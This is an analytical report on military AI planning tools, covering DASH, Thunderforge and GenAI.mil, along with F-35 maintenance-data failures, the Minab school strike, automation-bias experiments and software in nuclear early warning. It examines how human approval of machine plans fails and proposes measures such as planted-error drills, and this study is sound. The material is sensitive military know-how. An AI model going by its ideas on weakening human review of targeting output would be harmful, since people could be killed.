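| People | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Tools | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Validity | Tools "on par" with people; 70% for one tool | Best tool 97%, people 48% |
| Officers' caveats | Some plans not fully viable | Unfamiliar problems; no tool ready for use |

### How much faster, and how much better?

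Several figures exist for the tools' speed in DASH-2 alone. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, quotes an official figure of 16 times faster. Claude's numbers, 8 seconds against 16 minutes, imply 120 times faster. Breaking Defense also divided by the number of plans and got 400. These figures all measure how quickly options appear and leave out the time a person needs to read them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need fifty minutes for a single problem, and if 70 percent were valid, 90 of the 300 would be invalid.

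The validity figures for DASH-3 look more impressive, but they compare the best tool with typical human performance. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, says that seven teams supplied tools but gives neither an average for the tools nor a score for the best human crew. Henley also doesn't say how many plans the percentages are based on. If 97 of 100 plans were valid, the tool's true rate is probably between about 91 and 99 percent, but if 32 of 33 were, it could plausibly be as low as 85 percent.

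Colonel John Ohlund, the director of the DASH team, gave further caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put the crews under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the 97 percent score had also adjusted every spreadsheet in the briefing material beforehand and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The published times exclude this work, which someone would have to repeat in a real crisis whenever the documents changed.

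Ohlund could fairly reply that the people and the tools started with the same twenty or so pages of briefing, and that the crews forgot or misremembered much of it under pressure. Staffs in real emergencies also face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read. On this reading, DASH-3 is decent evidence that a well-prepared tool helps inexperienced people with an unfamiliar problem, but much weaker evidence about an experienced staff doing its usual work.

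Claude's example of a bad plan involved weather, which the DASH-3 simulation could not fully represent, and organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The 97 percent figure therefore does not show that the tools had stopped choosing infrared weapons on cloudy days. Ohlund also said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning output that the software had made up. That is reassuring, but a search for invented facts would not find a failure to account for clouds.

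Drafting a course of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that crews can carry out. If software got each step right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, only 67 percent of plans would be free of mistakes. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

*Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later two-week event that combined tools from earlier sprints and applied them to problems spanning air, space, sea and cyberspace. The Air Force observed faster decisions there too, according to *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026). In a further DASH event in 2026, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew, and competing companies' tools ran inside one government-owned program. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization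 in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers collected data on the crew's workload. It remains unclear whether the newer tools produce a larger share of workable plans.

### Two students against fourteen

An experiment at the US Army's staff college tested language models on slower, more traditional staff work. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes how 14 students analysed a mission by hand while two others used AI agents. Each agent was a language model with its own instructions and documents for one part of the job. Mission analysis is the step before developing courses of action, when the staff works out what the order requires, what forces are available, what the enemy may do and what could go wrong.

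The pair built one agent to study the whole order, another to analyse the enemy and terrain, and a third to combine their results into a timeline and a mission statement. A fourth turned everything into a briefing. The 14 students took about five hours, while the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents. That is roughly 70 person-hours of work compared with four.

The article rates the AI briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams. The agents' mission and problem statements were clearer than the students'. The enemy and terrain section scored only 30 percent, because the agent could describe a map overlay in words but not draw one. The briefing also lacked risk assessments and some other elements, because nobody had told the agents to produce them.

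The last failure is partly due to the design, because the agent that wrote the briefing saw only the other agents' output, not the original order. If an earlier agent left out a risk, the final agent could not recover it but could still produce slides that looked complete. An easy improvement would be to give the final agent the order and ask it to list whatever the briefing failed to cover.

The test scores a briefing by how closely it resembles the human one, which it treats as perfect. A briefing that corrected one of the students' mistakes would therefore lose points. The test also used only one team on each side and one scenario, and the article doesn't describe blind grading like the kind Kott's team arranged for CADET. The result is encouraging for text, but it can't show that a commander would have been better informed.

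In November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre tried models more broadly in an experiment called Frontlines of Rasputitsa. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) says that the experiment put AI into every aspect of a wargame at once. That is a good way to find problems, but it makes it hard to tell which uses of the model helped and which did harm.

### Thunderforge

The most ambitious American programme is Thunderforge, for which the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract in March 2025. The system also includes Anduril's Lattice software and language models from Microsoft, and its first users are to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command (DefenseScoop, 2025). The unit wanted it to help with "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment" (Defense One, 2025). Much of the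 benefit could still come from routine work, since collecting and analysing the logistics data for one operation can take hundreds of hours on old Pentagon systems, according to The Maritime Executive.

At first, the agents mainly reviewed plans. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, a summary of reporting by IEEE Spectrum, describes agents that examine a war plan in parallel, each from the viewpoint of a different military domain, and flag weaknesses that the planners overlooked. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. Reviewing is a sensible place to start, because a false warning wastes a few minutes of an officer's time, while a bad draft can affect all the planning that follows. That advantage is lost if the staff rely on the agents to find every weakness.

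The simulator was still planned in January 2026, when Tadross and Jonker (2026) wrote in *Securing America’s Decision Advantage*, a post on Scale AI's website, that agents "will be designed to run" thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action. By October, *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026) was describing Thunderforge as deployed at both commands, and said that agents could build a simulation scenario in hours instead of weeks. It also said that independent tests had found planning teams 36 percent faster at mission analysis, with work at least as good as that of control groups.

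This is the latest account of Thunderforge's status, but it summarises promotional material for a Scale AI eBook and does not name the organisation that ran the tests. The Defense Innovation Unit does not appear to have published its own evaluation. Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* also applies the 36 percent to all "strategic and operational planning time", rather than to mission analysis alone. If planning takes 40 hours and mission analysis accounts for ten of them, cutting mission analysis by 36 percent saves 3.6 hours, or 9 percent of the total. A reader of the advertisement would expect to save more than 14 hours.

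Even so, the 36 percent figure is more believable than the 400-fold speed-up from DASH-2, because it apparently covers a team's work from start to finish, including the parts that people still do. Similarly, DART saved far more time on a single simulation cycle than on a full analysis.

The Defense Innovation Unit is also paying for planning tools that deal only with supply. Jamison (2026), in *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts*, reports that two companies won contracts in February 2026 for a tool that would forecast needs weeks ahead and compare logistics courses of action. A supply plan should be easier to check than a campaign plan, because many of its errors are quantities that do not add up.

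In 2025 Chinese researchers at Xi'an Technological University made a larger claim. They said that a system built on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, while human planners would need 48 hours. That would give the humans about 17 seconds per scenario, too short to read one properly, so the 48-hour figure is probably not a measurement of real staff work. The claim is also only about speed, so it isn't evidence that the system's battle plans are better or worse than those of its American counterparts.

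### Chatbots for everyone

Many officers are more likely to use a language model through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot service, than through Thunderforge. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. The service began with Google's Gemini, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT joined on 31 August 2026. According to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026), the Pentagon has made using GenAI.mil mandatory and sends technical experts to help units adopt it.

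The service handles sensitive but unclassified information, which excludes most real war plans. The Pentagon still expects staff to use ChatGPT there for documents about planning and logistics, and Google's examples for Gemini included risk assessments for operational planning (Thubron, 2025, *Pentagon says its new military AI platform with Google's Gemini*). The chatbot comes without the rule checker and the simulator, so an officer who asks it for a draft has to check the plan against the rules and predict its results herself, or send it to someone with the right tools.

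A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, showed how quickly planners can lose a model. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and set a six-month deadline for removing its products. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reported in March that Claude was the only large model running on the Pentagon's classified systems, and that forces were still using it in the war with Iran. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal district judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions were "illegal and baseless". At the end of that month Claude was still not on GenAI.mil. A staff can lose its model because the supplier forbids a use or because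 the government bans the supplier. If the staff has kept a set of test problems with graded answers, it can at least find out quickly what the replacement does worse.

### What would count as good enough?

The closest thing to a published standard is the Air Force's phrase "viable and tactically valid", which its articles do not define. A usable standard would specify who judges the plans and by what criteria. The judges should not know which plans came from software, and the tests should compare the tools with experienced staffs on familiar problems as well as with tired crews on unfamiliar ones. The results should include how the average tool performed, since a command may not buy the best one.

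A tool should also cope with wrong inputs, which none of these experiments appears to have tested systematically. Testers could plant errors, such as a harbour depth in feet where the order uses metres, or two annexes that give different dates, and count how often the tool points out the conflict and how often it builds a plan on the error. They could also give the tool the same problem in ten different wordings. In the crisis simulations by Shrivastava and colleagues, rewording a question sometimes changed a model's answer. A planning tool with the same weakness could choose a different landing site because the order was worded differently.

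Many options are worth little if they resemble one another. If all ten of a tool's plans use the same airfield, and there is a 20 percent chance that the enemy closes it, the commander has a 20 percent chance of losing all ten. Two plans that use different airfields, each with the same independent risk, would both fail only 4 percent of the time. Testers should therefore count the options that differ in something a commander cares about, such as the route, the timing or the forces at risk.

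Any estimate of the time saved has to account for the time spent checking drafts. If a draft takes d minutes to produce and c minutes to check, a fraction v of drafts are valid, and the staff discards the rest and starts again, then the average time per usable plan is (d + c)/v. In the table, the drafting times and the validity figures in the top two rows come from DASH-3. The checking times and the other validity figures are invented.

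| | Draft (minutes) | Check (minutes) | Valid | Minutes per usable plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, unfamiliar problem | 19 | 5 | 48% | 50 |
| Best tool, easy to check | 1 | 5 | 97% | 6 |
| Staff, familiar problem | 19 | 5 | 90% | 27 |
| Weaker tool, hard to check | 1 | 20 | 70% | 30 |

The best tool is about eight times faster than a staff with an unfamiliar problem. The weaker tool drafts 19 times faster than people do, but once checking is included it is slightly slower than an experienced staff. The longer checking time is realistic for subtle errors, because an officer who did not write the plan has to work out the reasons for each choice before she can tell whether it is wrong. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command and control programmes, argued on a conference panel for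 starting with narrow uses, where operators still have a good idea of what the answer should look like. Checking is quickest for these problems, but a staff also needs the least help with them.

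## What mistakes do planning tools make, and do their users catch them?

An officer's ability to find errors in a machine-made plan depends largely on what caused them. Planning tools and similar military software have gone wrong because of bad data, badly chosen goals, unfamiliar conditions and enemy deception. Language models have added another problem by producing fluent text that hides gaps.

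### The F-35's missing records

The Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) manages maintenance, spare parts and mission planning for the F-35 fighter. Many of the aircraft's parts have an electronic record that includes how long the part may stay in service. Under F-35 policy, an aircraft may fly only if ALIS holds all of these records.

GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) reports that users at all five bases its auditors visited said records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing. ALIS then signalled that the aircraft should stay on the ground, even though mechanics often knew that the parts were safe and correctly installed. One base had between 0 and 400 such problems a week over six months in 2019. Many parts arrived without their records. GAO cites the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of F-35 Ready-For-Issue Spare Parts and Sustainment Performance Incentive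 Fees* (2019), which found that 213 of the 263 spare parts delivered to one site in June 2018 had no records.

Users caught many of these errors because they could inspect the part, but the checking took a lot of work. Staff at one base estimated that they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year manually tracking information that ALIS should have recorded, about the work of three to five full-time people. Squadron leaders decided whether to fly aircraft with faulty records, and at one base they commonly approved aircraft with more than 20 of them. Users told GAO that people who kept ignoring false alerts might one day ignore a real one. One commander normally made his mechanics fix the data first, but said that in a war his squadron would fly without it.

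This is the opposite of automation bias. Researchers call it disuse, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are often the cause.

ALIS can also make an aircraft seem more reliable than it is. Pilots sometimes have to reset the F-35's mission systems in flight, which could be very dangerous in combat. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, reports in *F-35 Lightning II*, its review of the 2025 fiscal year, that ALIS cannot log these resets automatically and that pilots tend to underreport them. The reliability figures therefore miss many of the failures. A machine-learning model trained on the same records would miss them too, and a mechanic would have no faulty part to inspect.

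The Pentagon is replacing ALIS with a system called ODIN. In 2014, GAO recommended that the Pentagon measure how well ALIS performed, and in April 2026 the Pentagon documented that it had set up such measures for ODIN. It can now find out whether ODIN is better, but having these measures does not yet show that the records are accurate.

### Stale data and the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation based on unnamed officials, says that walls separated the school from the compound by about 2017. An analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system with no link to the main targeting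 database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

The Minab school strike was a targeting error, but the staff used Maven, the platform on which Transportation Command was building its logistics tools. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, citing Bloomberg, reports that some staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* points out that faster processing could not correct information that had never reached the right database.

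CNN gave a somewhat different account in July 2026. Its sources said that the targeting systems did flag some Iranian records as outdated, and that senior commanders approved some of the affected strikes anyway for "expediency", according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this. Both accounts could be true of different people, but they call for different remedies. A better warning would help staff who expected the software to find old data, but not commanders who had decided to go ahead despite a warning.

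### Goals that leave something out

Software can meet its target and still fail its users, as TATR could when it counted every enemy flight as equally dangerous. A contract can have the same fault. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) compares the readiness the armed services wanted with the readiness at which the main contractor began to earn part of its incentive fee. In 2021 the Navy wanted its F-35Cs to be able to perform all their missions 75 percent of the time, but the contractor could earn part of the fee at 7 percent. For the Air Force's F-35A, the figures were 72 and 48 percent. GAO concluded that the incentives had not achieved the readiness goals, partly because of this mismatch.

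No software set those thresholds. But if a planner gave an optimisation program the contract's figure as its goal, the program would treat 48 percent as success and might then move spare parts elsewhere. Checking the program's arithmetic would not reveal the problem, so someone would have to ask why the goal was 48 percent.

### Unfamiliar conditions and enemy deception

Software can also correctly apply rules that do not suit the situation. In 2003 US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute these accidents to both human and machine failures, including an error in an automated decision aid and an organisation that relied on automatic settings by default.

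According to the British accident report on one of the aircraft, a Tornado, the battery's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria covered such missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The aircraft did not answer the electronic signal that would have identified it as friendly, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general, with little on how to spot a false alarm.

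An enemy can also create misleading data on purpose. From the late 1960s the US Air Force dropped sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos, in an operation called Igloo White. Computers in Thailand used the signals to estimate where trucks would be, and aircraft then bombed those places. The historian Paul Edwards writes that the North Vietnamese learned to fool the sensors with decoys such as recordings of truck noise. The computers could then process every signal correctly and still direct aircraft to a decoy. An analyst would need another kind of evidence, such as photographs of the road, to detect the deception.

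### Fluent text that hides a gap

Older planning software usually left a visible blank where information was missing, but a language model can write a sentence that hides the gap. "The brigade will draw fuel from host-nation stocks" sounds like a decision, but nobody may have asked the host nation or found out how much fuel it has. In the US Army staff-college experiment, the AI agents produced a finished briefing without risk assessments.

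*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that a language model's explanations make its advice seem more credible. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which fluent assistance left people feeling that they understood a subject when they had learned very little. An officer with the same false sense of understanding may not realise that the tool's advice still needs checking.

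### The laboratory evidence

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not warn them, and an error of commission when they follow the machine's wrong advice.

An experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999 helped establish that people using a computer aid can miss events it doesn't report and follow its wrong instructions. They had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Half had an aid that was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges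 contradicted it.

People are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to attend to, according to a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites another review that found people made more errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a tool can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

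### Spotting aircraft in nine countries

In a journal study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias on a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training.

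People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving its advice. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with a modest background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. The researchers see this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people know enough to trust the technology but not enough to recognise its limits. However, there were few people at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

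These figures include changes made when the advice was correct, so they are not error rates. The participants also had good reason to accept help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Those who got every practice question right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25 percent of the time.

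### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. These results cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
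| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer when the AI advice was right, as a share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely to follow bad advice. They also changed their answers more often for a tested adviser (8.5 percent of the time) than for one still in training (4.6 percent), while the matched public sample showed almost no difference between the two.

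Training is plausible as an explanation, but the experiment can't confirm it. The cadets were better at the task, although their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and none had yet served as an officer.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion, or rejection of good advice, but the figure may greatly overstate the problem. They say they looked for cases in which the AI's advice contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet they report 516 trials, close to the roughly 524 expected if 236 cadets each played five easy rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them. Random advice would have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those trials. The figure therefore seems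 to include many cadets who had nothing to change because their first answer was right and matched the AI's advice.

Aversion to automated systems can still be deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

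Neither aircraft experiment used a language model, and no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often officers or analysts catch the errors in a language model's plan. The Air Force's DASH experiments and the staff-college trial compared the plans or briefings themselves. The nearest evidence is a civilian trial described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Correcting a plan usually takes much more effort than correcting a label, so officers may do worse.

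### The objection of the 1980s

Computer scientists raised a more basic concern when DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility began in 1981 as a group of computer scientists worried about nuclear destruction (Finn and DuPont, 2020, *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*). Its early members read military planning documents and published technical criticisms of how the armed forces meant to use computers in battle.

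Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman wrote the group's best-known critique of the programme in 1984. They argued that programmers find many of the errors in a large program only when people use it in real conditions, and nobody can reproduce a major war to test software. An exercise includes only what its organisers thought of, and the programmers have probably thought of much the same things. A mathematical proof shows only that the program matches its specification, which may have left out something important. Battle software would therefore get its first full test in battle. Artificial intelligence would not remove the difficulty, since its programs were weakest in situations that nobody had foreseen.

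Defenders of planning aids can reply that much of what these programs do is the same in peace and war. An aircraft carries the same load on an exercise as in a war, and a port has the same number of berths. Testers can give a scheduling program the data planners had on the first day of a past deployment and compare its predicted arrivals with the actual ones. FRESH ran on the Pacific Fleet's live data, and Kott's team graded CADET on past exercises. The reply is strong for software that checks transport feasibility, but such software was not the main worry of battle management's critics.

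Testing supports only limited conclusions. If a tool gets through 300 independent tests without a serious failure, its true failure rate is probably below about 1 percent, provided that future problems resemble the tests. Suppose it fails on 1 percent of familiar problems and 30 percent of unfamiliar ones. If half the problems in a war are unfamiliar, it will fail about 15 percent of the time, and its users could not have predicted this from 300 tests on familiar problems.

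Testing on past operations is a weaker reply when the enemy's choices matter more, because the record shows only how the enemy responded to the commander's plan, and the enemy might have responded differently to the one the software prefers. Language models are also harder to test this way. If a model is tested on the 1991 Gulf War, its training data probably included how the war ended. There are no past operations on which to test plans for a large nuclear war, so the 1984 objection still applies to them in full.

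### Why an approval step can fail

Armed forces often answer these concerns by requiring a person to approve the software's output. Suppose a deployment plan has 1,000 entries and 50 of them are wrong. A conscientious officer has time to check only 120 entries, and she catches four out of five of the errors among them. Some of the errors may also come from the database she checks against, and she will miss those because the entry and the database will agree.

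| | Errors left if her sources are independent | Errors left if half the errors come from a shared database |
|---|---|---|
| She checks all 1,000 entries | 10 | 30 |
| She checks 120 entries in two hours | 45 | 48 |

More time helps much less when the officer has no independent source to check against. At Minab, a reviewer could have studied the main targeting database for a week without finding the analyst's note. Recent satellite images would have helped, but only if someone had the time and a reason to look at them.

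A better tool would not necessarily make the approval step work better. If the plan had only five errors, the officer would usually find none in a two-hour check. After a month of such checks, she might reasonably conclude that they were a waste of time. The pace of operations adds to the pressure to skip the check. In Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared many of the targets beforehand, but according to Zee News, Maven had cut much of that preparation from hours to minutes.

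The organisation may also make it hard for her to reject a plan. If she rejects a sound one, everyone will see the delay, while an error she misses may never be traced to her. Kahn and colleagues point out that if staff are following standing procedures that place more trust in an algorithm than it deserves, the organisation caused the mistake, rather than anyone's automation bias. Training the individual officer would not change those procedures.

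### Showing assumptions

One remedy is for the software to list what its plan depends on. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A paragraph on why the western port is the best choice may only persuade the reader, while a line stating that the plan assumes 400 tons a day, based on a port report from 3 March, shows her what to check and whom to call.

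The software should also show how the result depends on each assumption. If the plan fails when the port handles less than 390 tons a day, the planner should call to check the port's capacity. If the plan still works at 200 tons, she can spend her time on something else. The software can list only assumptions that someone has recorded, so it would not have shown that the Minab compound now included a school.

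### Independent recalculation

A person can also work out an answer before seeing the software's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. In both aircraft experiments, participants had to commit to an answer before they received advice. Staffs usually see the machine's answer first, so they may follow bad advice more often than the cadets did. Nobody has time to write a whole plan twice, but an officer could estimate a few important figures, such as the total tonnage and the last arrival date, before opening the software's plan.

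A second program can check the rest, as long as it does not share the first one's data. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. It could have saved the school only if it searches systems like the one that held the 2019 note, and the published accounts do not cover this. A language model used as the second program may simply accept the first one's output. *Trusting the Tool* tests language models for this deference when they use another program to look for security flaws.

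### Planted errors

A commander can measure how well a staff checks plans by secretly putting errors into drafts. Airport security services similarly project images of fictional weapons onto baggage scans. If the commander plants 20 errors and the staff finds 12, the estimated detection rate for errors of that kind is 60 percent, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent.

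The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If the staff catches 60 percent of all errors and found six real ones in the same plans, the plans probably contained about ten, of which about four remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Wrong dates are easy to plant, but inventing a convincing but outdated intelligence report takes a specialist. The organisers must also remove every planted error before anyone acts on the plan. No published study appears to have tried this with a military planning staff, though it would be fairly cheap in an exercise.

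Planted errors also give people a reason to keep checking a tool that is usually right. In a later experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that students made fewer errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. More than fifty governments have endorsed a political declaration that calls for training to reduce automation bias, and regular drills with planted errors would show whether the training works.

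### Limits on use

Limits can stop a staff from approving more than it can check. A command could cap the number of entries one officer approves in an hour, or have the software refuse any target whose record nobody has reviewed in the past year. It could also let the software change cargo flights automatically but require a new human review of any action that could kill people or can't be undone.

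ALIS had a strict limit of this kind. An aircraft with a missing record was not supposed to fly, but so many records were missing that squadrons routinely waived the rule. If CNN's account is right, commanders also went ahead despite the warnings about old Iranian target records because they were in a hurry. For its limits to hold, a command has to fix the data that trigger false alerts and decide before a crisis who may waive a limit. That person should not be the one responsible for meeting the deadline.

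## Should software have a part in nuclear decisions?

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, whereas a squadron that waives a rule about missing records can ground the aircraft again the next day. Nuclear forces have still used software for decades, and people who argue about whether it belongs there often have different uses in mind.

It makes little sense to be for or against "AI in nuclear weapons" as a whole, because software could do several different jobs, and someone may reasonably want it for warning and oppose it for launching. Suppose radar operators report missiles heading for the United States. Software may have helped them identify the tracks, which is the job of warning. Months earlier, other software helped planners at Omaha prepare the strikes a president could order in reply. During the crisis, a third program could predict how the enemy would react to each strike,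 to help the president choose. In principle, a fourth could order the launch.

More than 60 specialists reached a similar view at a roundtable in February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they listed eight possible uses, from weapons research and maintenance to directing the forces, and treated planning and advising leaders as separate uses. They thought research was among the less risky uses and that decision support could be extremely risky.

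The role of a program can also change without anyone rewriting the program. For example, planners might use a tool to rank twelve options so they know which to work on first. In a crisis, a general with only ten minutes might read the president the top three. The tool would then be used to inform a leader's decision, although its testers had checked only whether it saved planners time. The Federation calls this "function creep" and lists preventing it among its policy options.

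### What is publicly known

AI is most visible in early warning. US early-warning radars already detect and track missiles semi-automatically, while people interpret the results (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to remove false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

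Much less is known about how options are prepared, including whether any of the planning software at Omaha learns from data. In 2025 the leader of Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate that the command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate decision-making". He added that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". He did not name a system in this statement, which Peters (2026) quotes in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*.

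Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They thought the Pentagon was more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They named only one nuclear use, cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn, direct and restrain nuclear forces. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, has a project on AI in these systems. Its staff went to Strategic Command's symposium in the summer of 2026 to discuss the project's "emerging findings" (Cortino 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*).

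No government has publicly said that its leader has an AI adviser for nuclear decisions. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* says that leaders will probably use AI this way more often, but that few countries are likely to let software fire the weapons. The nearest known example of automated launch is a Soviet system that predates language models.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

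On 9 November 1979, screens at several US command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Simulated data from a test had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off before officers established that the attack was not real, which they did within minutes by checking with the radar and satellite stations. None of the stations had detected a launch.

The second alarm came on 3 June 1980. Displays at the Strategic Air Command in Omaha showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more. The screens cleared and later showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed a different attack. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers doubted the warning because the numbers changed without any pattern and the command posts' screens did not match. The sensor stations again reported nothing.

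The same fault came back three days later, and engineers traced it to a single chip in a communications computer. The computer constantly tested its lines by sending messages in the form of attack reports, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failing chip changed some of the zeros to twos. The messages lacked a common kind of error check that would have exposed the change.

Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, discussed both incidents in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987). He argued that nobody could make such computers reliable enough to justify launching on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land. Better chips and error checks would prevent known faults, but designers also forget things, operators make mistakes, and nobody can test the whole system in a real attack. He was especially worried about a false alarm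 during a crisis. In June 1980 US-Soviet relations were poor, but no confrontation made an attack seem imminent. If Soviet forces had already been on alert, the same flickering numbers might have been much harder to dismiss.

People caught both errors and no missile was launched, but they relied on sensor reports that had not passed through the faulty computer, and on having a few minutes to get them. The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 was a closer call. A satellite system reported a handful of American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had no independent evidence in time. He judged the alarm false partly because a real first strike would probably have involved many more missiles. Agahi's main reservation about using AI in warning systems is that it may lack this kind of political and military context.

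New warning software could help with some of these problems. Agahi suggests using it to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and to spot sensors that appear to be malfunctioning. Machine learning also has better data here than in any other nuclear role, because countries launch rockets often. But if testers have 300 real launches a year, a filter that wrongly dismisses one launch in 1,000 has a 74 percent chance of getting through the year without a miss. An enemy planning a surprise attack would also try to make its missiles look different from those in the records.

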